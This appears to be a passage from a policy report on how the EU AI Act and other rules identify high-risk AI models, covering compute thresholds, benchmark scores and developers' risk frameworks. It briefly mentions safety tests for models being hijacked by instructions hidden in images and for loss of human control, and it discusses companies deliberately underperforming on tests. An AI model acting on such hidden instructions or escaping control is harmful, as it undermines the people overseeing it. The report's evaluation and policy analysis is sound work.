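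Distillation leaves a larger gap, because the Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to teach a small model with another 10²⁴. The parent is in the stricter tier if the company releases it. The small model's counted total is only about 10²⁴, even though it may have inherited much of the capability that made the parent worth regulating.

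Heim and Koessler distinguish deliberate avoidance of a compute threshold from ordinary technical progress. A developer that finds a better training method needs less compute for the same result, whether or not it intended to avoid the threshold. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but a regulator relying on training compute would miss the resulting model in either case.

### GPT-5 and the shift to later training

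In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. They knew that later improvements could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought these were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

That recommendation soon became outdated. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for later training, which made it harder to treat this phase as negligible. By 2025, Heim and his colleagues wanted to count later training too. They say in their Joint Research Centre report that they probably would not have anticipated this change a year earlier.

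In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI has not published either compute figure, so the comparison is an informed estimate. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

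If the estimate is right, GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 but was less capable. This matters little for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because both models were probably above it. But a threshold set between their two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Compute can therefore separate frontier models from much smaller ones, but it may not rank frontier models correctly by capability.

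*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. According to the paper, pre-training remains important, but reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have grown in relative importance. A law that counts all training compute, as the AI Act does, can at least include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

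### Compute spent when people use a model

A model can also use extra compute after training, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best answer. The text model with 70 billion parameters from the earlier examples uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at two operations per parameter, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases.

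Additional attempts help more when a successful one is easy to recognise. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each piece of code and see whether it works, whereas someone trying to fix a failed virus culture may need days in a laboratory to check a single suggestion. Repeated attempts should therefore add more to the risk of cyberattacks than to biological risk.

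*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) presents results in which performance kept improving as the compute used to run a system grew 10,000-fold. It also warns against extrapolating too far, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Training still limits what a model can achieve with more time.

If lawmakers counted inference compute toward the threshold, a model's legal status would depend on how people use it. The same model might be in the stricter tier when a bank lets it work for hours but not when a student wants a quick answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law might keep 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training as one threshold and add a lower one. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as the developer having trained the model for long reasoning, because otherwise it would replace the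 higher one.

Erben and colleagues leave this compute out because they regard such techniques as something customers adopt after release. That is only partly true, because developers also train models to reason at length and sell them with settings that control how long they do it. The AI Act counts the compute used for this training but not the compute used to produce each answer, so the best way to find out what longer reasoning adds is to test the model with those settings turned up.

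### How quickly the compute for a given capability falls

Better training methods, designs and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first required *C*₀ FLOP requires

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. The table starts from a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

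| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Even the slowest of these rates is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. After three years at that rate, matching a model trained at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the threshold. At six times a year, it takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, so the compute test would no longer indicate that even the basic rules apply.

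The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. The low end is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI's researchers, who found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, an improvement of roughly 2.8 times a year. Other estimates compare the compute used to train older and newer models with the same benchmark scores. These can give much higher rates because they also include gains from distillation and from training aimed at the skills tested.

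The highest rate cannot be projected far ahead. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold each year, three years of progress would reduce a 10²⁵ FLOP training run to about 32 hours on a single H100 chip at 40% utilisation. Nobody has come close to training a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 with so little compute. A high rate may be realistic for some tests over a short period, but lawmakers should not treat it as a stable rate for general capability.

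To get a better estimate, researchers would have to train large models repeatedly, removing one improvement each time to see how much it contributed. Erben and colleagues report that this is prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading models, and they ask whether regulators should fund such experiments.

Developers have mostly used the savings to build better models rather than to spend less. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Efficiency also tripled each year, so a leading developer could train each year's model with the equivalent of 12 to 15 times the previous year's compute. Researchers call raw compute adjusted for efficiency "effective compute". Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure.

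### Whether images buy the same ability as text

The scaling laws behind compute thresholds come mainly from studies of text models. The AI Act counts a FLOP spent on video the same as a FLOP spent on text, though the two may not add equally to a model's abilities.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan and colleagues studied models trained on mixed types of data. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven types, including text, images, speech, computer code and descriptions of molecules, using models with between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. The loss for each type followed a scaling law of the form given above, but with its own constants, so doubling the model size or the amount of data reduced the loss more for some types than for others.

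They then trained models on pairs of modalities. To predict the loss on a mixture, they averaged the two separate losses, subtracted a term for how much training on one modality helps with the other, and added terms for competition between them. The competition terms shrink as the model and its data grow. A small model may therefore do worse on a mixture than two separate models would, but a large one may do better. They tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding models trained on one modality.

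In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on text and images from the start. They found that loss fell with scale much as it does in text-only models, though at slightly different rates for different kinds of data. Models without a separate image encoder did at least as well as models with one, and compared best at smaller sizes. A multimodal model's design can therefore affect how much it improves with the same compute.

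Both studies suggest that compute predicts the performance of multimodal models when the design and data mixture stay the same. Neither establishes how to compare gains across modalities. A lower loss on images means the model predicts image data better, but there is no natural way to convert this into better answers about computer code. The studies also did not test the skills that the AI Act's stricter tier is meant to address, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

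The model in the earlier example receives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training on text and 3.8 × 10²⁴ on images, audio and video, so the law treats it like a text model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The multimodal model will be better at reading photographs, and if the modalities help each other, its training on images, audio and video may also improve its text. But that training is unlikely to improve its text as much as the same amount of training on text would. For the severe risks that depend mostly on written knowledge, total compute therefore probably overstates the multimodal model's capability relative to the text model's.

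To measure the difference, researchers could train two models of the same size with the same total compute, one entirely on text and the other with a third of its compute on images. They would give both models the same written tests in biology, programming and planning, and also test the second with pictures. The results would be most useful if the experiment were repeated at several model sizes, because competition between modalities seems to decrease with scale.

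Heim and Koessler would set a separate compute threshold for a specialised field only if compute predicts risk there and the threshold would not cover too many developers. A lower threshold for video generators, which the AI Act's annex might allow, would need evidence on both points. So far, researchers know more about how compute reduces errors in generated images than about how it changes the harm people can do with them.

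### How many models exceed the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. At least one, xAI's Grok 3, had probably exceeded 10²⁶. Nobody can update these counts with much confidence because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally do not disclose training compute, and good public estimates are lacking.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. It forecasts that each year will add more models than the one before. Such forecasts are uncertain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

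If the median forecast is roughly right, a tier that lawmakers designed for a handful of models would cover well over a hundred. The AI Office would then have to review many models far behind the leaders, leaving its staff less time for new models with unfamiliar abilities.

### The case for raising the threshold to 10²⁶

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though they agree that developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above a fixed level of capability, so it has to rise as the leading developers use more compute.

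The AI Act measures models against the most advanced ones, and its thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art". In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the leading models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Once developers began to exceed 10²⁶, the Act's original threshold of 10²⁵ also covered models from the previous generation.

Lowering the threshold would also create problems. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement for three years, the Commission would have to reduce it to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. More than 200 models were already above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so the change could cover many that nobody considers advanced. It would also cover old models that used a lot of compute inefficiently, unless the law added a condition on training date.

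The case for raising the compute threshold also depends on familiar capabilities becoming less worrying over time. This may happen if people learn to defend themselves, for instance by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. For some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, there may be no equally quick defence. If a model could give such help in 2023, the existence of better models in 2026 would not make it safer, and cheaper training would let more organisations build a model like it.

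Public figures don't establish whether GPT-5's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If it did not, the higher threshold would have missed one of the most capable models of its time, and the Commission would have had to designate it. Erben and colleagues recognise that improving existing models with little compute could break the connection between compute and capability and make compute-based rules ineffective, though they saw no sign of this when they wrote. The estimate for GPT-5 is a reason to check for this before raising the threshold tenfold, although it doesn't prove that the connection has broken.

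### Thresholds that move with the largest training runs

Lawmakers could link the threshold to the largest known training run instead of updating it manually. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier number than a fixed threshold would produce.

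Although setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run gives the regulator stability, it leaves developers unsure whether their models will be covered. Suppose the largest known run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵, and a company training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ prepares to comply. If a rival then announces a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁵ and the company's unchanged model is no longer covered. The rival could also time its announcement to exempt one of its own smaller models.

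Setting a compute threshold relative to the largest training runs requires reliable figures for those runs, which developers often keep secret. This method also does not account for gains in efficiency. If the leading companies stopped increasing their compute and improved their models through better methods, the threshold would stay the same while models below it became more capable.

The proposal also does not address the problem of multimodal training. If a company used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a video generator, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ for every model, including language models. A language model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then fall below the threshold and avoid the extra duties. The Commission could prevent this by using the trend across several developers, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a more robust basis, and by leaving out models that mainly generate images or video.

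They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months should allow for roughly a doubling. They lean towards a permanent expert body that can also react between reviews. Unlike an automatic formula, such a body could take account of efficiency and test results, but it would need skilled staff and would give companies less certainty. Publishing the expected range of future thresholds would help, since training runs usually take two to six months.

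The EU could reduce the conflict by applying Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. It could keep notification and basic testing at 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve the most expensive duties for models above 10²⁶ FLOP or models with worrying test results. The Commission would still get information about cheaper models, and many developers would avoid most of the cost. But the Commission could not do this by changing the threshold alone, because Article 55 applies all four extra duties to every model in the tier.

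## Triggers based on measured capability

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of inferring it from the model's training compute. Article 51 of the AI Act allows for this, but by July 2025 the Commission had not adopted any official benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a test that could fill the gap. The paper is in the same Joint Research Centre series as Erben and colleagues' study of compute and, like that study, does not represent the Commission's position. The test combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score.

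### From benchmark results to a single score

The regulator, perhaps with an expert group, first chooses the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that researchers already accept and that together cover a variety of general skills. The tests should also be public and cheap, costing no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. They suggest six benchmarks and tried the method with four:

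- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten possible answers.
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest problems in a large mathematics collection.
- **HumanEval:** short programming tasks.

The other two tests evaluate agents on software repair and machine-learning engineering. They cost more to run, so the researchers would use only part of each.

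They ran 33 models on the four benchmarks. A result of 60% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so the next step puts the results on a common scale. If *xᵢ* is a model's result on benchmark *i*, *mᵢ* the average for all the models and *sᵢ* the standard deviation of their results, the standardised result is

*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*) / *sᵢ*.

A model one standard deviation above the average gets a 1 on any benchmark.

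Hobbhahn and colleagues then use principal component analysis, which chooses a weight *wᵢ* for each benchmark so that the sum Σᵢ *wᵢzᵢ* varies as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and they interpret it as a measure of general capability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. It accounted for 69% of the variation among the 33 models, and the next two components accounted for 18% and 6%.

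Once the regulator has fixed the averages, standard deviations and weights, they reduce to a formula that anyone can apply to the original results, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1:

score = 2.60*x*₁ + 3.27*x*₂ + 2.30*x*₃ + 1.98*x*₄ − 5.25.

Here *x*₁ is the result on MMLU-Pro, *x*₂ on GPQA-diamond, *x*₃ on MATH-level-5 and *x*₄ on HumanEval.

The four benchmarks have nearly equal influence. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because the models' results on it varied least, so each percentage point counts for more.

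Finally, the regulator picks a reference model it considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration, which puts the threshold at 0.99. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

### Two invented models

The table applies the formula to two invented models. The weaker one falls below the threshold of 0.99 and the stronger one exceeds it.

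| Benchmark | Weaker model's result | Contribution | Stronger model's result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | **0.47** | | **1.66** |

Many models are so far below the frontier that running every benchmark would waste money. The researchers would therefore begin with MMLU-Pro and stop if a model scored below 65%. They would then apply illustrative cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. The weaker model scores exactly at all three cut-offs, so it would proceed to the full calculation and fall short there.

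A regulator would need to publish the coefficients to more decimal places than the formula shows. With the rounded values, GPT-4o's results give about 0.98, just below the threshold that GPT-4o is supposed to set.

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although its training compute was nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the parameter method, a third of the EU threshold. A capability trigger with GPT-4o as the reference would therefore have covered DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B, the reverse of the compute presumption. With the stronger o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have qualified, and neither of the invented models would have.

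### Adding vision to the weaker model

All four benchmarks consist of text, although the reference model also handles images and sound. Suppose the developer of the weaker model adds an image encoder and keeps the language model frozen. The model can now interpret laboratory photographs and operate a computer from screenshots, but it answers the text questions as before, so its score stays at 0.47. If the developer trained the whole model on images, its text results might change a little, but it would have to gain 16 percentage points on GPQA-diamond to reach the threshold through that benchmark alone.

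The regulator could add an image benchmark to the set. This would fit the selection criteria, since Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that cover skills the others miss. But their statistical method could give the image benchmark little or no weight, because the first principal component captures what the benchmarks have in common. If the models' scores on the text benchmarks were correlated with each other but not with their image scores, the image benchmark would get a weight of zero. It would get a substantial weight only if models that did well on text also tended to do well on images, and then it would add less new information.

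Text-only models are also hard to score because they have no result on an image benchmark. The regulator could enter a zero, estimate a result, or leave those models out of the analysis. Each choice changes the averages and weights, and therefore the scores of all the other models.

A simpler version of the method lets the regulator set the weights itself. With equal weights, the weaker model averages 0.59 on the four text benchmarks and GPT-4o averages 0.64. If the regulator added an image benchmark on which the weaker model scored 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.60 (two more invented figures), the averages would become 0.64 and 0.63, and the weaker model would pass the reference. That would be sensible if the images showed failed laboratory experiments, but hard to justify if they showed dog breeds.

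Audio versions of the existing questions would test whether a model understands speech, but would reveal little more about what it knows. Video generation tasks often have no answer key. Wiedemer and colleagues judged many of Veo 3's clips by eye, but a legal trigger needs scoring that a company and a regulator can repeat with the same result. A model that only generates video cannot take the four text benchmarks, and the proposal does not specify how to classify a model without a score.

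### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes to the data would change the order of the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and *D* the number that have swapped places. Identical rankings give 1. The 33 models form 528 pairs.

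Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97, meaning about nine pairs had swapped. Removing any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Even when the researchers calculated the weights from only three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

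A model's score near the threshold can be unstable even when the overall ranking is stable. Mistral Large scored 0.94, 0.05 below GPT-4o, and could have closed that gap by answering about three more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. The smallest random errors in the researchers' test shift a model's score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation), more than twice the gap. A fair rule would need a margin of error, or repeated tests for borderline models.

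The researchers also note that nobody has fully shown what the first component means, and that its structure may change with the choice of models and benchmarks. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the Act, and want any policy based on it to let regulators replace it when better tests appear.

### Measuring generality

The Commission identifies general-purpose models mainly by compute and type of output. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring generality itself. Burden and colleagues start with 14 abilities drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence and keep four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The ten they leave out include visual and auditory processing.

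Burden and colleagues have a language model use written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of each ability. For example, a question may require little attention but a lot of logic. They reject a simple average of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty. To measure a model's logic, testers group the questions by their logical demand and leave out those that demand more of another ability. The tested model's capability level is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The existing set contains more than 16,000 rated questions.

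They would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 10ˡ could solve a task at level *l*. One person in a thousand could solve a level 3 task. At level 5, researchers would need to test about 100,000 people to expect one success, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

On the existing scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but think 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o would narrowly miss that threshold, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass with 4.13. This may reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold more than a real difference in generality between the two models.

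Their treatment of modality is unusually clear. Testers should present the questions in a form the model can handle, and if it handles several, only its best result counts. If *a*(*d*, *k*) is the model's level for ability *d* in modality *k*, its overall level for that ability is

*A*(*d*) = maxₖ *a*(*d*, *k*).

Adding vision can never lower this number, and raises it only if the model does better with images than with text. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved small mazes better when they were presented as text than as images, so its image result would not raise the number.

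Taking a model's best result is a reasonable rule for judging generality, because a model that reasons well in writing is broadly useful whether or not it can process images. A model that generates only speech or only video could also qualify, provided someone builds suitable tests. But the best result doesn't reflect any capability a new modality adds below that level, so regulators could not use the same score to decide whether image input had made a model more dangerous.

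### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

General capability is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a model with mediocre results on general tests may still help effectively with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines capability with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour. Vanschoren also co-wrote the capability proposal, so the two reports complement each other but are not independent.

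All general-purpose models would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models above a minimum capability, and weaker models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for particular risks, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

Many of the necessary tests are immature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, many of which cover only a narrow problem. Cybersecurity has fairly well-developed benchmarks, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. On AI Luminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time. These failure rates reveal problems but don't measure how likely a failure is to cause serious harm.

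Safety benchmarks can detect some effects of modality that text-based capability scores miss. Some cybersecurity tests check whether instructions hidden in a picture can hijack the model, an attack that works only on models with image input. Another benchmark tests disinformation that combines text and images. If the developer of the weaker invented model gave it vision, its capability score would still be 0.47, but these tests could reveal new weaknesses.

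However, many safety tests measure ability and safeguards together. A model that could explain how to make a weapon but always refuses would pass. Because the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models, a good safety result would not rebut the presumption, though a bad one might support a designation.

### Definitions relative to the frontier

Lawmakers could define the frontier by how far a model lags behind the best, instead of choosing a reference model. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines frontier models as those that outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities.

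If a trigger covers every model within a year of the frontier, the number of models in scope depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50 to 80 in a year. Every model that scores at least 50 qualifies, which could include many cheap ones. If the best score rises only from 50 to 52, a model still needs at least 50 to qualify, but that is nearly as hard as matching the leader. Brundage and colleagues point out that a slowdown could leave very few models in scope. If it lasted, competitors might catch up and the number would grow again.

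A one-year lag has the advantage of moving the threshold without a new decision by the regulator, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues would have experts update the reference model every six months. But someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide whether to compare video generators with language models or only with one another. The AI Act also leaves that second question open.

Definitions of this kind also miss narrow models that have dangerous skills but low general scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could apply when a model meets any one of several tests, one for general capability and others for particular risks. They concede that thresholds based on compute or revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

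### Capability levels set by developers

Leading developers already use thresholds for particular risks, and some American states require large developers to publish the frameworks that contain them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each severe risk it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at High. For a model at Critical, it also commits to having them in place during development.

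In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This definition describes the harm much more directly than a score on GPQA-diamond does, but it requires more judgement, because testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether a model that succeeds in a simulation would also succeed against a real target.

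Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people who have only basic technical training, while CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could cause far greater damage. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it acknowledged in the system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible, but whether such help crosses CB-2 depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement.

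GPT-6 Astra is an example of what can change when a model crosses a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

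The Critical level therefore affected work inside the company and who could use particular abilities, but did not prevent the release. A single compute threshold could not have separated Astra's ordinary uses from its most dangerous ones. The designation had no direct effect under the AI Act, which has no equivalent level. Modality played no obvious part in the designation. Astra accepts images, but OpenAI defines the level by what a model can do to computer systems, whatever kind of input it uses.

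### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to set similar thresholds. The chapter applies to models already in the AI Act's stricter tier, so its thresholds determine what a provider has to do next, not which models the law covers.

Each provider writes a framework that sets risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance. The provider chooses how much risk it considers acceptable, but cannot simply loosen its criteria when it wants to release a model.

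Before release, the provider identifies the model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. These always include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the provider decides whether to continue developing, selling or using the model based on the result. The provider gives the AI Office the full framework within five business days of its confirmation.

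The Code treats modality as one possible source of risk. An appendix lists the ability to process several modalities among the relevant model capabilities, alongside others such as tool use and long-term planning. The Code does not set a tier for image input or treat a model as riskier just because it handles more modalities, so a provider has to assess what a new modality enables the model to do. If adding vision materially changed a model's capabilities, the provider would also have a reason to review its framework before the usual 12-month deadline.

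The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may soon cover many models besides the most advanced ones. They ask the Commission to consider capability-based thresholds, among other remedies.

### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

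A benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models get nearly everything right, because a few ambiguous questions can then decide their order. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025, they thought that HumanEval had plausibly reached saturation and that MMLU-Pro might be close. On their formula, which uses four benchmarks, a model with perfect results would score 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11.

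The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because the answer key contains some errors. The researchers would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, and would replace saturated benchmarks every six months. But new benchmarks change the weights and the meaning of the score, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and any others near the threshold.

Burden and colleagues' method handles this better. Testers can add harder questions and rate them on the same scale, so an old result of 4.1 still means the same thing. Testers still need questions that the best models cannot answer, and they rely on a language model to rate the difficulty correctly.

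Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public questions so that companies can test their own models, but suggest that regulators also keep hidden ones. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar hidden ones, it was probably trained on the answers.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

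A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 in the trial of the principal-component method, near the bottom of the list, because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek developed R1, scored 1.83. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first step.

The entry for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is also implausibly high, at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. The researchers estimated a few missing results statistically, which might explain the figure. They warn that the trial had many known failures and that a real version would need much more rigour. Errors in one model's results can also affect how other models are assessed, because those results help to set the averages and weights used for all of them.

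Hobbhahn and colleagues would reduce the problem by specifying the prompts, settings and number of runs. For agents, they would require a basic set of tools but not the best possible setup, because they only want to compare models. That works if all models benefit equally from better tools. A model with image input may gain much more than a text-only one from tools that show the screen, and a test that offers only a command line would not measure that difference.

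A company that wants to avoid extra duties also has a reason to do badly on the capability tests, and the screening steps make this easier. The stronger hypothetical model scores 1.66 overall, well above the threshold, but its developer could avoid the other tests by lowering its MMLU-Pro result from 75% to 64%. The researchers reply that a poor score would harm the company's reputation with customers. They would also forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the results, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations.

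The argument from reputation is strongest when customers see the same score as the regulator, but a company could advertise a better result obtained with other settings. The researchers would therefore use the regulator's score if the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the company claimed to have used. This would catch a company that misreports its test, but it does not settle what happens when the regulator gets a better result with different tools. Choosing screening tests at random, and announcing them only after the company has submitted its model, would make it harder to target a single benchmark.

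### Who judges the results, and when

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra had reached Critical, and Anthropic decided for itself that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Brundage and colleagues liken such self-assessment to companies "grading their own homework". They add that companies' frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work. The Astra case shows that a company may apply a threshold against its own commercial interest, but outsiders cannot tell from one designation how many borderline cases went the other way.

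Independent testers could help, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time in specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI. Developers decide how much access these testers get, which may discourage harsh conclusions. The EU Code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones.

Test results also arrive late, so a capability trigger alone could not require precautions during training, or protection against theft in the weeks before a model's first full test. Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, would reduce this problem.

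Developers can also test unfinished models. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life. Signatories can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or the tools and access that users get. A developer adding vision could set one point after the image training and another before it lets the model control a computer. Both would need tests with images, since repeating the text benchmarks would miss most of what had changed.

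## Triggers based on company size, spending and number of users

Outside the EU, lawmakers have mostly set a higher compute threshold and added a test of the developer's finances. The compute figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and to describe how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

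The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or less than 12 days.

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes as a category similar to the AI Act's systemic-risk models. The definition referred to broad training data, a wide range of uses and dangerous abilities, and did not distinguish text from images or sound. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the figure of 10²⁶.

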